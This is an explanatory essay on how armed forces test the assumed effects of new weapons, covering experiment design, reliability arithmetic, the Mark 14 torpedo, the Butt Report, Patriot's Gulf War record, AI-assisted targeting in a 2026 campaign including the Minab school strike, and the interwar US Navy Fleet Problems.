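# How armed forces test what new weapons are assumed to do, from fleet exercises to military AI

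## Doctrine, assumed effects and the kinds of test

Military doctrine is the official account, taught to units, of how a force organizes itself and fights. When a new weapon arrives, staff officers must decide which units get it, who commands it and what it is for. They usually begin with an operational concept, a proposed way of fighting with the new capability that the force has not yet adopted as doctrine. Both concepts and doctrine rest on assumed effects, results that their writers attribute to a weapon before anyone has observed them under realistic conditions. One such assumption was that tanks would break through a defended line, and a more recent one is that an AI planning tool will let a headquarters decide faster than its enemy.

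Officers have long tried to check such claims in peacetime. According to the National Research Council's *The Role of Experimentation in Building Future Naval Forces* (2004), the founders of the US Naval War College wanted a place where future commanders could develop tactics by experiment, which in 1884 meant simulating fleet maneuvers on a tabletop. Armed forces have since added weapon trials, large exercises, experimental units, computer simulations and formal test programs.

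### Why doctrine comes before evidence

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Experimentation for Force Development Handbook* (2021) describes a process in which a board approves an operating concept, experimenters explore it and work out what equipment it needs, and only the matured result goes into doctrine. But the ministry concedes in the handbook that much of its capacity for experiments had gone into developing equipment and near-term adaptation. Less of that capacity went to concepts, where most assumed effects first appear.

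Part of the reason is that wars are rare. Brian McCue (2005), in *Wotan's Workshop*, a study of military experiments before the Second World War, likens the decades after the Cold War to the years from 1918 to 1939, because in both periods technology changed a great deal while the major powers had few chances to see what it did in battle. A weapon from such a period has no combat record, so whatever officers write about its use is a forecast. They still have to write something, because crews need to be taught. The National Research Council endorses an earlier naval panel's view that experiments are the next best thing to operational experience. It also doubts that the US Navy and Marine Corps would have changed how they fought without the urgency of war, however persuasive the modeling and gaming had been.

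Budgeting also gives a service that wants a weapon a reason to state its effects early and firmly, when it knows least about them. The National Research Council found that the result of a successful experiment is very hard to exploit if the service has put nothing in its budget plan to follow it up. In the Navy and Marine Corps programs it reviewed, experiments had changed tactics, training and small items of kit, but no major piece of equipment had moved directly from an experiment into procurement.

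Early doctrine is still reasonable, because a force with no idea how to use a weapon can't train with it or even design a decent test of it. It becomes a problem later, when readers of the manual can no longer tell the effects someone observed from those someone only hoped for.

### The four links of an assumed effect

An assumed effect usually packs several claims into one sentence. It helps to pull them apart into a chain of four links:

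1. The weapon works. It does physically what its designers intended.
2. Ordinary crews can use it, with the training, sleep and spare parts that ordinary crews get.
3. It still works against an opponent who adapts to it.
4. Success in the fight produces the larger result that the doctrine writers expect.

Suppose an army buys a small drone that hunts howitzers, and its draft doctrine reads: "A brigade with these drones will silence the enemy's artillery and can therefore attack without heavy losses." The manufacturer's own pilots fly twenty sorties on a desert range against parked howitzers and hit eighteen. These results support the first link, but they do not show whether a conscript with three weeks of training can do the same at night in sleet. Enemy gunners who have lost a few howitzers will start moving after every shot, setting out decoys and jamming the drone's radio. Even if the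 drones destroy every howitzer, the attack may still stall in a minefield.

Rough arithmetic shows how little the range trial settles. Suppose the four links hold with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, each given that the earlier ones hold. The probability that the whole promise comes true is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.19. Perfecting the drone would raise the first probability to 1.0, but the product only to 0.21. A hundred more sorties on the same range would only refine the army's estimate of the first probability, which it already knows best.

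A failure is likewise evidence only about the link where it occurs. If half the drones never take off because their batteries are flat, the army learns about the batteries from those failures, but not about how well enemy gunners can shoot drones down. An assurance case (a set of claims, the evidence for them, and the argument that connects the two) is one formal way to keep track of which evidence bears on which link.

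### Exercise, demonstration, experiment and test

McCue attributes part of the confusion about experiments to how much they look like exercises and field tests. But people run each of these to answer different questions, and the answers bear on different links.

| Event | Question | Link it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Training exercise | Is this unit getting better at its tasks? | None directly; sometimes the second |
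| Demonstration | Can the system do this at all? | First |
| Experiment | What changes when a unit uses the new capability? | Any, depending on the design |
| Developmental test | Does the system meet its technical specification? | First |
| Operational test | Can typical users accomplish their mission with it under realistic conditions? | Second, and the third if the enemy side is free to adapt |

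The most important distinction here is between a demonstration and an experiment. According to McCue, an experiment needs an event with more than one possible outcome, a question with more than one possible answer, and a way of matching outcomes to answers, usually fixed beforehand. In his example, litmus paper can turn red or blue, and the chemist knows before dipping it that red means acid. If only one outcome is possible, the event is a demonstration. If people decide what the outcome meant only after seeing it, McCue calls the event an exploration. Both can be worth doing, but neither tests an assumed effect.

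Official vocabulary is much looser than this. A tutorial at I/ITSEC, a US conference on military training and simulation, lists "demonstration experiments" as one of the Defense Department's three types of experiment. Names also change for reasons of reputation. Kenneth Strayer's *The Use of Advanced Warfighting Experiments to Support Acquisition Decisions* (1999) describes how the US Army renamed its "Advanced Warfighting Demonstrations" of the 1990s "Advanced Warfighting Experiments". General Gordon Sullivan, the program's architect, recalled that the first name wouldn't have satisfied anyone. The new name fits an event only if somebody can say in advance which result would count against the idea being tested.

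Exercises cause a different problem because their purpose is to teach. *The Art of Military Experimentation* (McCue 2004) gives anyone running these events the maxim that "an experiment is not an exercise." Exercise players bend the rules, and commanders often tolerate this as a sign of initiative, but in an experiment the same behavior can ruin the data. The National Training Center, the US Army's desert training ground in California, is set up for training, and Strayer notes that the setup makes a visiting unit unlikely to win any given engagement. Losing is good training for the unit, but it is hard to tell from the defeat how well the unit's new equipment performed.

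Developmental and operational tests are part of the formal process of buying equipment. The Army's test command insisted that the experiments Strayer studied could not replace operational testing, and US guidance still distinguishes between them. DAU's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's school for procurement staff, says that prototypes may go through demonstrations, experiments and red teaming, in which a group plays the opponent to find out how a system fails. Prototypes that become part of major programs must still go through developmental and operational testing.

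In a wargame, players make decisions for opposing sides in a simulated conflict, usually without moving real forces. The opposing force is the unit or team that plays the enemy. In free play, both sides choose their own actions and either can win. Drawing on experience of Army concept experiments, Bradford and Gellert wrote for the US Army War College that a useful result requires, among other basic conditions, an adaptive and well-resourced opposing force. This is sensible because a scripted enemy does not test the third link.

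Adjudication is the use of rules and judgment to decide who hit whom. The two sides don't fire live rounds at each other, so an umpire, a control staff or software has to decide. Umpires did this for tanks and antitank guns in the US Army's 1941 maneuvers, and the control staff did it in Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American joint experiment. An assumed effect can enter the results unnoticed at this step. If the rules give a new missile a four-in-five chance of killing a tank, the missile will look deadly in the results because the rules assumed it was.

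Finally, a baseline is the performance of a comparable unit without the new capability. Without a baseline, evaluators have nothing to compare a result such as "the brigade destroyed forty vehicles" with.

### Kass's four requirements

Richard Kass gives the most usable account of what makes such an event trustworthy in *A Framework for Understanding Experiments* (2008). He spent 18 years with the US Army's test command and seven running analysis for the joint experiments of US Joint Forces Command. Kass reduces every question about a new capability to the form "does A cause B?", where A is the capability and B is some gain in effectiveness. An experiment is valid if it gives enough evidence to answer that question. In his running example, a two-day exercise, a unit searches for targets with its current sensors on the first day and with new sensors on the second, and the experimenters compare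 the percentage of targets it detects each day.

The first requirement is that the unit actually uses the new capability. Kass reports that this is where most experiments go wrong. The software may crash, the operators may have barely trained on it, or nobody may have worked out good tactics, so the unit has to invent them during the first trials. *Framework For Understanding Experiment Design Validity* (Kass, 2009), a briefing for US test officials, adds that the scenario may never give the players an occasion to use the capability. If the new sensors were down for most of the second day, nobody can learn anything about them from an unchanged detection rate.

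Next, the experimenters have to be able to detect a change. Weather, target behavior, crew skill and sloppy data collection all make results vary, which can hide a real improvement. To make an improvement easier to detect, experimenters can hold conditions steady, calibrate their instruments or run more trials. They can also accept a higher risk of false alarms in order to miss fewer real effects. Kass lists an overly strict statistical threshold among the causes of missed effects, and suggests accepting a 10 percent risk of a false alarm instead of the customary 5 or 1 percent.

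Third, they have to isolate the cause. If detections go up on the second day, the new sensors may be responsible, or the operators may have got better at finding targets. A calculation in Kass's briefing shows how badly this can mislead. In it, the exercise lasts four days and the new sensors are no better than the old ones, so either set earns one point a day. Practice adds nothing on the first day, one point on the second, two on the third and three on the fourth.

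| Order of use over four days | Old sensors | New sensors |
|---|---|---|
| old, old, new, new | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| old, new, old, new | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| old, new, new, old | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

In the first order, worthless sensors appear to more than double the score. Only the last order, which Kass calls counterbalanced, correctly shows that they make no difference, and it does so only if the operators learn at a steady rate. If they pick up most of their skill early, so that practice adds 0, 2, 3 and 3 points, the same order gives 5 for the old sensors and 7 for the new. Testers can instead give the two sets of sensors to two different units, which removes the problem of order, but one unit may be better than the other. Random assignment or careful matching helps when there are enough units.

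The fourth requirement is that the result carries over to real operations. This depends on typical soldiers rather than what Kass's briefing calls a "golden crew," on equipment that behaves like the version the force will own, and on a realistic scenario with an enemy who reacts.

These ideas are still in use. *A Hybrid Approach to Combat Simulation Experimentation* (Willis, Bayer and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the US Army's Maneuver Battle Lab, starts from the last three of the four.

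The four links describe what must be true for the doctrine to be right, while Kass's requirements describe what makes a single test believable. A test can meet all four requirements without testing the fourth link. In the sensor example, the experimenters measure detections, so even a flawless experiment would show only that the new sensors find more targets. The claim that finding more targets wins the battle needs separate evidence.

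### Control against realism

Kass says no experiment can fully satisfy all four requirements, because they conflict. To detect a change and isolate its cause, an experimenter wants to run the same battle many times and vary one thing, but an enemy with freedom of action won't fight the same battle twice. Repetition also creates a problem, since players who have seen a scenario three times know where the ambush is.

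In *Conducting Warfighting Experiments at the National Training Center*, a briefing from the research organization RAND, Jon Grossman (1995) concluded that an experiment at the center could give important qualitative insights but that the numbers from a single unit's visit would be of limited use. Strayer cites RAND's estimate that statistically meaningful results would take at least twelve visits; the Army's experiment there in March 1997 had one. The center trained about one brigade a month, so twelve visits would have taken up about a year of its schedule.

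Kass recommends favoring control when the expected effect is small, and realism when it is large, to see whether the effect shows up with ordinary units in operational conditions. The rule is reasonable, but it depends on the expected size of the effect, which for a new weapon is itself an assumption and often the one in dispute. Enthusiasts who expect a revolution will choose the big free-play event, where it is hardest to tell what caused the result.

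The methods differ in the same way. A computer simulation with no human players can replay an identical battle hundreds of times while analysts change one parameter, so it isolates causes very well, but critics can always question its assumptions. Using a real staff with simulated forces restores human judgment but also human variability, and Kass notes that people often play differently against a computer than against other people. Players in a wargame might fight the same campaign twice with different equipment, but so much else changes between runs that nobody can say what caused any difference in the results. Field experiments come closest to war, but they require a working prototype and forces seldom repeat them.

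McCue thinks people overvalue realism. A field exercise is a model of war just as a computer program is, he argues, and people should judge it on more than how it looks. Every exercise differs from combat in some ways, which he calls artificialities. The experimenter's main duty is to keep them from producing a wrong conclusion, and removing them is secondary. His favorite example is the Pacific Fleet's school for fighter direction officers, which used tricycles to represent aircraft. The exercise looked ridiculous, but it produced new knowledge about directing fighters. McCue credits a sound theory of which features of the real problem mattered. That condition is hard to meet with a new weapon, because its users may not yet have such a theory.

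Since one event can't test everything, Kass recommends a campaign of experiments that combines methods to make up for each one's weaknesses. In one version, analysts first simulate many combinations of forces and scenarios, then run a single live exercise or wargame with the most promising combination, then adjust the simulation to match what happened and rerun the alternatives. For the live event, he advises picking the scenario in which the new capability has its best chance, reasoning that if it fails there, it will most likely fail elsewhere. A failure is therefore very informative, but a success shows only that the capability can work in favorable conditions, which is weak support for a doctrine meant to cover all the other scenarios.

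## Weapon trials and combat records

The easiest thing to check about a new weapon is whether it works at all. Testers can fire it and look at the result without needing an enemy or a brigade. Armed forces have still got this badly wrong, sometimes well into a war, because they fired too few shots and did so in favourable conditions, or because they misread the results.

### How many successes are enough

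Suppose testers fire a weapon n times and it works every time. Call its true reliability R, the chance that any single shot works. If the shots are independent of each other, the chance of an unbroken run is Rⁿ (R multiplied by itself n times), which shrinks as the run gets longer. Testers who want confidence C that the weapon is at least that reliable need a long run, one that a weapon of exactly reliability R would manage with a chance of only 1 − C. Solving Rⁿ = 1 − C for n gives

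n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 95 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence, that is ln(0.10) / ln(0.95), or −2.303 / −0.0513, which comes to 44.9. The testers need 45 straight successes.

| Reliability to show, at 90% confidence | Straight successes needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 22 |
| 95% | 45 |
| 99% | 230 |

Testers who plan for one failure need 77 shots, rather than 45, to support the same claim of 95 percent reliability. Even a weapon that is 99 percent reliable has about a 36 percent chance of failing at least once in 45 shots.

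The arithmetic is wrong when the shots aren't independent. Forty-five missiles from one production batch may all have a good solder joint that the next batch lacks, in which case the results apply only to that batch.

Testing also goes wrong when the trials don't resemble service. In 1991 a battery of Patriot, an American air-defense missile system, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. A software error made its tracking less accurate the longer its computer ran, and according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the computer had been running for over 100 hours. Testers who restarted it before every shot could have recorded hundreds of successes without encountering the error.

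And somebody has to be able to tell a success from a failure, which is harder than it sounds.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the main torpedo of American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had developed it on a small budget at the torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island. According to the Naval Undersea Museum, the station designed three related torpedoes for $200,000, mostly fired exercise versions to save money, and almost never fired a live torpedo at a real target. Each Mark 15, a destroyer torpedo of the same period, cost $10,000, so 45 live shots would have cost $450,000, more than twice the budget for designing all three.

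The chapter *Torpedoes* in the bureau's official history describes the Mark 14's failures frankly. The torpedo ran an average of ten feet too deep. A gear that sensed water pressure was supposed to hold it at its set depth, but the designers had moved the gear toward the tail, where it didn't respond properly. Newport checked depth with a recorder inside the torpedo, but the recorder was also badly placed and erred in the same way. The station occasionally fired a torpedo through nets as a cross-check. Because nets sag and drift in a current, the engineers trusted the recorder when the holes in the net indicated a different depth.

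Practice shots hid the problem further. Exercise torpedoes carried a buoyant head so that crews could recover them, and this head stayed light when the bureau increased the real charge from 507 to 668 pounds. In fleet exercises, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target ship, which avoided damage to both, and nobody measured how far under they passed. Filipoff's *How the fleet forgot to fight* points out that the Navy's prewar wargames and fleet exercises did not prevent the failure, and these practices may be part of the reason. One good warning came in 1938, when half of a destroyer command's torpedoes malfunctioned off California and many came up with mud on their heads from a seabed 90 feet down. The bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling.

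The magnetic exploder, the Mark 6, was faulty too. It was designed to detect a steel hull's effect on the earth's magnetic field and set off the warhead underneath the ship, where there was no armor. In May 1926 a torpedo with the new exploder sank an old submarine, and the bureau held no more destructive tests of the exploder before the war. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* counts two live shots, one of which passed under the target without exploding. One success in two shots shows only, with 90 percent confidence, that the exploder works at least 5 percent of the time.

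Engineers ran most of the later tests at a single magnetic latitude, although the earth's magnetic field varies from place to place and the torpedoes would be used in the South Pacific during the war. Secrecy kept the exploder from the fleet until the summer of 1941, so submarine crews had no chance to find its faults before then. But in 1939 a physicist visiting Newport, working with some assistants, found four causes of premature explosions in about a week and told the bureau that the engineers weren't testing the exploder properly. The bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate.

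If the torpedo struck a hull, the exploder had to fire by contact instead. Its firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's course, and a hard impact could jam it. Staff at Newport had noticed friction on the pin in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring. The problem returned unnoticed when torpedoes became faster and hit harder.

In combat, each fault kept crews from noticing the next. When a torpedo passed far beneath a ship, the crew learned nothing about whether the exploder worked. Early in 1942 the bureau advised captains to aim ten feet under the keel so that the magnetic feature would detonate the torpedo. Because of the depth error, the torpedoes passed about twenty feet under, often too far for the magnetic feature to react. Errors could also cancel out. Some torpedoes that captains had aimed at a ship's side ran beneath it and were set off by the magnetic feature, and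 the damage made them seem to have run correctly.

Submariners worked this out with crude tests in the summer of 1942, firing Mark 14 torpedoes through nets and measuring the depth error. The official history says the commander in chief of the fleet ordered the firings. The Naval Submarine League credits Charles Lockwood, an admiral commanding submarines in the southwest Pacific, who risked his career by testing the weapon without specific approval. On 1 August the bureau told the fleet about the ten-foot error, and captains allowed for it.

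The torpedoes now ran shallow enough to meet a ship's magnetic field from the side, and some exploded as much as 50 feet short. Submariners thought this happened to about 10 percent of their shots. The bureau, working from combat reports, put the figure at no more than 2 percent. An early explosion can look like a hit through a periscope, so neither side could prove its number. In the summer of 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his crews to switch the magnetic feature off.

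After that, detonation depended on the contact pin. In July 1943 the submarine Tinosa crippled a huge Japanese oil tanker and kept firing at it. The crew claimed 12 hits from 15 torpedoes, but only the first two salvos produced explosions. The captain brought one torpedo home, and inspectors found nothing wrong with it. At Pearl Harbor, Lockwood's men fired torpedoes into a cliff and dropped inert warheads onto steel plates, while the bureau fired at armor plate in Chesapeake Bay. Both groups found that the pin was jamming. According to the dates in NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, a lighter pin and a stronger spring fixed the problem in September 1943, 21 months after the United States entered the war.

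Combat statistics had been little help. In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported over 600 hits and nine contact-exploder failures from more than 1,800 torpedoes, and the bureau stayed confident because of numbers like these. Crews also overcounted the ships they sank. According to the Defense Media Network, American submarines claimed 211 ships sunk in 1942, but a postwar check of Japanese records lowered the total to 109.

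The bureau's chief, Admiral William Blandy, then made it permanent policy to test every torpedo device in conditions as close as possible to battle before adopting it as standard. He added that the bureau could have done much of the wartime test work years earlier, even on peacetime funds. It could have afforded the tests using a net, a cliff and a steel plate on that budget, though perhaps not the forty-five live shots.

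### The Butt Report

Britain's Royal Air Force had a similar problem with its crews' reports. In the summer of 1941 it was telling the cabinet that a large proportion of its bombs were hitting their targets in Germany. It bombed at night, and the crews' reports were usually the only evidence of where they had been. But the Air Ministry had begun to fit bombers with cameras that took a picture when the bombs dropped.

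Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, asked David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant on his staff, to check the crews' claims. Butt identified the ground shown in more than 600 of these photographs from June and July 1941 and compared it with what the crews had claimed. War History Online's *Revealing the Ineffectiveness of Early British Night-Bombing Raids* puts the sample at more than 500 sorties against 48 targets.

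About one in three of the aircraft that reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. That was a generous standard, since a circle of that radius covers almost 80 square miles. In the Ruhr, Germany's heavily defended industrial region, the share was one in ten, and on nights with a new moon one in fifteen, as War History Online also reports. Many aircraft never reported an attack, and only about one in five of all sorties had come within five miles of the target.

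The method was strong because it did not depend on the crew's judgment. It could not show what damage the bombs did, but given these results, that limitation mattered little.

Bomber Command continued bombing at night, but policy changed. In February 1942 the Air Ministry directed the command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, which in practice meant aiming at whole built-up areas. A radio navigation aid called Gee came into use that March, and in August the command formed a Pathfinder Force to find and mark targets for the other bombers. Butt's report was only one of the reasons for these decisions. Gee and the Pathfinders addressed his finding directly, while the new targeting policy avoided the problem by choosing targets large enough to hit. That policy rested on another assumption, that bombing cities would break Germany's will or ruin its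 production, which photographs of aiming points could not test.

### Patriot and the standard of proof

When Patriot crews fired at Iraqi missiles in early 1991, they kept hardly any record comparable to the photographs Butt had. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by a panel of physicists, reports that crews didn't routinely run data recorders, apparently because they feared the recorders would cause malfunctions.

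Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, told Congress that, by the Army's account, every engineering test of the newest Patriot against missile targets had succeeded. But the Army had adapted Patriot to stop Soviet missiles that flew at 5,200 to 5,900 feet per second. Iraq's modified Scud flew at 6,500 to 7,200, according to GAO testimony by Davis (1992), in *Operation Desert Storm*. The Scud also tended to break up on the way down, so its warhead fell among pieces of the missile.

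In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush visited the factory that made Patriot and announced, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992) later compared his claim with the revised figures. Estimates of Patriot's success kept falling as people demanded stronger evidence. The rows below that use the strictest standards of evidence come from Hildreth and from GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a full report that followed Davis's testimony.

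| What counts as a success | Share of Scuds engaged |
|---|---|
| Patriot "intercepted" the Scud (Bush, February 1991) | 41 of 42 |
| Warhead destroyed, disabled or diverted from the defended area (project manager, February 1992) | about 70% |
| The Army's revised count of successes (April 1992) | 59% |
| The Army has high confidence that Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead | 25% |
| Strong evidence, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud | about 9% |
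| Credible data for every step of the Army's own scoring method | at least one engagement |

With about 44 engagements, 9 percent is four Scuds.

The higher scores relied on two kinds of evidence, both biased toward success. One was the "probable kill" signal on the operator's screen, which meant that a Patriot had exploded near the point where the computer expected the target to be. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, the missile's fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which it would be effective, and the computer would still record a probable kill. The committee also found that crews had fired at least 45 percent of the 158 missiles at debris or false targets.

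The other evidence was the lack of damage on the ground. If nobody had reported a crater from an exploding warhead, the Army assumed that Patriot had destroyed the warhead. Davis objected that some units never looked for craters. In Saudi Arabia, a single engineer inspected impact sites during a total of 24 days, often after others had filled in the craters. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up and landed as duds, so the Army had no baseline for how many warheads would have failed anyway.

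Hildreth also noticed that the Army expected Patriot to destroy Scuds because it had done so in tests, and that where the records had gaps or contradictions, the scorers seemed to settle them in favor of a kill. The Army's assumption had therefore influenced the score. It probably didn't help that the scoring team came from the Patriot program office, related Army offices and Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer. Hildreth proposed adding categories for "probable kill", "probable miss" and "unknown", since the Army's scheme had no way to record doubt.

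Some of the disagreement was about what Patriot was supposed to do. The project manager counted a Scud that Patriot had pushed outside the defended area as a success, while Israeli assessors counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. Either definition can be defended, but readers can't tell from the percentage alone which one was used. The Army's score also left out the number of missiles fired. The deputy project manager thought that number was irrelevant, but a commander with a limited stock needs to know whether a Scud takes two missiles or ten.

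Theodore Postol of MIT counted 31 attempts to intercept a Scud in television news videos, of which 24 were clear misses, according to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992). GAO's experts replied that such video could not determine how many attempts had succeeded. News cameras took 30 frames a second, and a Scud could move up to 70 meters between frames, while a Patriot had to explode within roughly 10 meters of the Scud to be likely to destroy it.

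The footage can rule out a hit, though. If the fireball appears hundreds of meters from the warhead, the interceptor missed even allowing for an error of 70 meters, and a flat picture can only make the distance look shorter than it was. Sullivan and colleagues reviewed the technical objections and found most of them unconvincing. Three defenders of the system, including a Raytheon engineer, replied at length in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman, 1999). The footage is good evidence against a success rate of 59 percent, but it doesn't establish any particular lower rate. The true rate will probably remain unknown without the recordings. Hildreth notes that Patriot's reputation had meanwhile helped to justify larger budgets for missile defense.

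### Targets generated and targets checked

The rest of the doctrine for an AI tool that recommends targets also depends on the tool working, but here working means correctly judging that a particular building is currently what the database lists it as. The biggest case so far is Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that merges satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, ranked targets by importance within the system. An article in the defense journal War on the Rocks says the system generated and prioritized roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The article counts 13,000 strikes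 over 38 days and cites a claim by Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind the system, that it reached 5,000 targets in a single day. Military Times, relying on The Washington Post, counts different things for the first day, reporting that the software produced hundreds of sets of coordinates and that US forces as a whole hit more than 1,000 targets.

All of these figures measure output, and a program that picked buildings at random could also produce 5,000 targets a day. To find out whether the targets were correct, someone has to go back to each one with better information than the planners had and establish what was there. Nobody has published such a check for Epic Fury. The latest public accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024, and War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon has no independent way to update them.

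The details of one error are public. On the first day two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an American analyst had remarked on changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the database planners use to develop targets. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the entry.

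People still dispute how much AI contributed. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), so most of the detail comes from anonymous officials. In March, former military officials blamed the people who compile and review target lists, and pointed out that an internet search could have turned up the school (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*).

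Officials involved in the inquiry later gave a longer list of causes in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026): outdated intelligence, a rushed schedule for finalizing targets, cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians, and too much reliance on AI. Some Central Command personnel apparently expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence by itself, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data. Nothing in the reporting shows that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes clear.

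These accounts are compatible. People wrote the false entry and failed to correct it, and some of those who might have caught it seem to have trusted the software to catch it. Such trust is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It also repeats the mistake made with the depth recorder at Newport. If a ranking tool and the planners use facts from the same database, a match between their results is not evidence that the database is right.

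Other evidence is thin. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike and another American attack on the same day were war crimes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's earlier use in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians. *Targeting Overhaul* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes may well help, but they add a new assumption, that an AI check will catch a stale entry, and no test of it is public.

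One documented disaster doesn't give an error rate. If 1 percent of the 13,000 strikes hit the wrong target, there were 130 mistaken strikes, and most mistakes attract less attention than a destroyed school. Investigators could estimate the rate from a fairly small sample. By the formula for trials without a failure, if they drew 230 strikes at random and found no wrong target among them, they could say with 90 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of the targets were correct. They would need evidence from outside the targeting database and a definition of a wrong target written before they started.

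## A series of fleet exercises: the US Navy, 1923–1940

Although the US Navy couldn't spare live torpedoes for testing, it sent most of its big ships to sea nearly every year for mock battles. It called these exercises Fleet Problems and held 21 of them between 1923 and 1940. Two sides under different admirals received conflicting missions and decided how to carry them out. No single Fleet Problem was much of an experiment by Kass's standards, because the weather, commanders, ships and missions all changed at once. But an admiral could try an idea one winter, defend it before hundreds of other officers, and watch a rival try something different the next year.

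According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Albert Nofi's history of the Fleet Problems, the fleet had few demanding deployments overseas, which left time for the exercises, and slow promotion and low turnover let its crews become very skilled.

### Games, exercises and critiques

Many of the ideas began at the Naval War College in Newport, where student officers fought naval battles on charts and a checkered floor. *Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2018) argues that these games contributed enormously, perhaps decisively, to the fleet that fought Japan. Friedman and John Scott Logel, who teaches wargaming at the college, described how the games worked in *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a Hoover Institution online discussion. Students played both sides, and each side tried to wreck the other's plan. As far as Friedman can tell, British and Japanese officers mostly walked through their own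 plan and asked what might go wrong with it. At Newport, small tactical games led up to one big game a year, usually a war against Japan, which planners called by the code name Orange. The 1923 rules ran to 110 pages. In the 1930s, the staff could take 57 minutes to work out the results of three minutes of gunfire.

The Navy had been pairing games with exercises at sea since before the First World War. *Exploring the Options* (Hone, 2019) describes the rules that the commander of the Atlantic Fleet issued in 1913. The fleet was to use the game board to demonstrate tactical concepts and the exercises to learn how spray, smoke and sun affected them. Each ship appointed an umpire, who rolled dice to decide the effect of guns and torpedoes. The commander warned that careless scoring could spoil an otherwise excellent maneuver.

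Between the wars this became a cycle, which Captain Roncolato, a retired destroyer commander writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, describes as a triangle. The college sent its conclusions from the games to the fleet, which used them to plan the next Fleet Problem. The results went back to the college and to the office of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer, whose staff used them to set priorities for research and equipment. By 1939 more than 90 percent of the Navy's admirals had studied at Newport, so the people at all three corners had played the same games.

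Each exercise ended in a critique that usually lasted several days and could draw hundreds of officers, according to a review of Nofi's book by The Tides of History. Some of the criticism reached the newspapers. In 1924 the Secretary of the Navy published a report in which the fleet's commander, Admiral Robert Coontz, called his submarines the worst combatants in the fleet, according to the Press Association's *United States' Navy*, which ran in New Zealand. Coontz also complained that slow supply ships held the whole fleet below 10 knots, Time magazine reported.

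Different people had the power to act on different lessons. A captain could change how his own ship worked. Joseph Reeves, commanding the Navy's first carrier, a small converted coal ship named Langley, sped up flight operations and changed how the crew arranged planes on deck, although some experienced aviators thought this dangerous. Fleet commanders could try new formations, and the Chief of Naval Operations could change the war plan. The General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised on ship design, began consulting the college again in 1924 after a gap of 13 years. In 1930 the college's president answered a question about the next carriers with statistics from that year's games, and Friedman thinks the answer shaped the next class. The number of ships still depended on treaties and Congress.

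### Fleet Problem IX

In January 1929 a Black fleet had to disable the Panama Canal and a Blue fleet had to protect it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, about 70 percent of the Navy's battleships and destroyers took part, and the Army helped Blue with planes and troops. Two new carriers, Lexington for Blue and Saratoga for Black, joined a Fleet Problem for the first time. Each could carry more than 80 aircraft and steam at 33 knots.

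Black's commander, Admiral William Pratt, planned to loop south toward the Galápagos Islands and approach the canal from an unexpected direction, but the exercise budget didn't cover enough fuel to take all his destroyers that way. Reeves, by now the admiral in charge of the carriers, proposed sending only Saratoga and one cruiser at high speed, and Pratt agreed. Historians now remember the exercise for the independent carrier task force, which the tight budget had helped to create.

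Blue's commander, Admiral Montgomery Taylor, kept Lexington near his battleships to protect her. On 25 January, after a false report of the position of Black's battleships, she was launching a strike when those battleships, which had been only 15 miles away, came out of a squall and opened fire. By the rules she should have sunk, but the umpires wanted to keep her in the exercise, so they ruled her heavily damaged and limited her to 18 knots.

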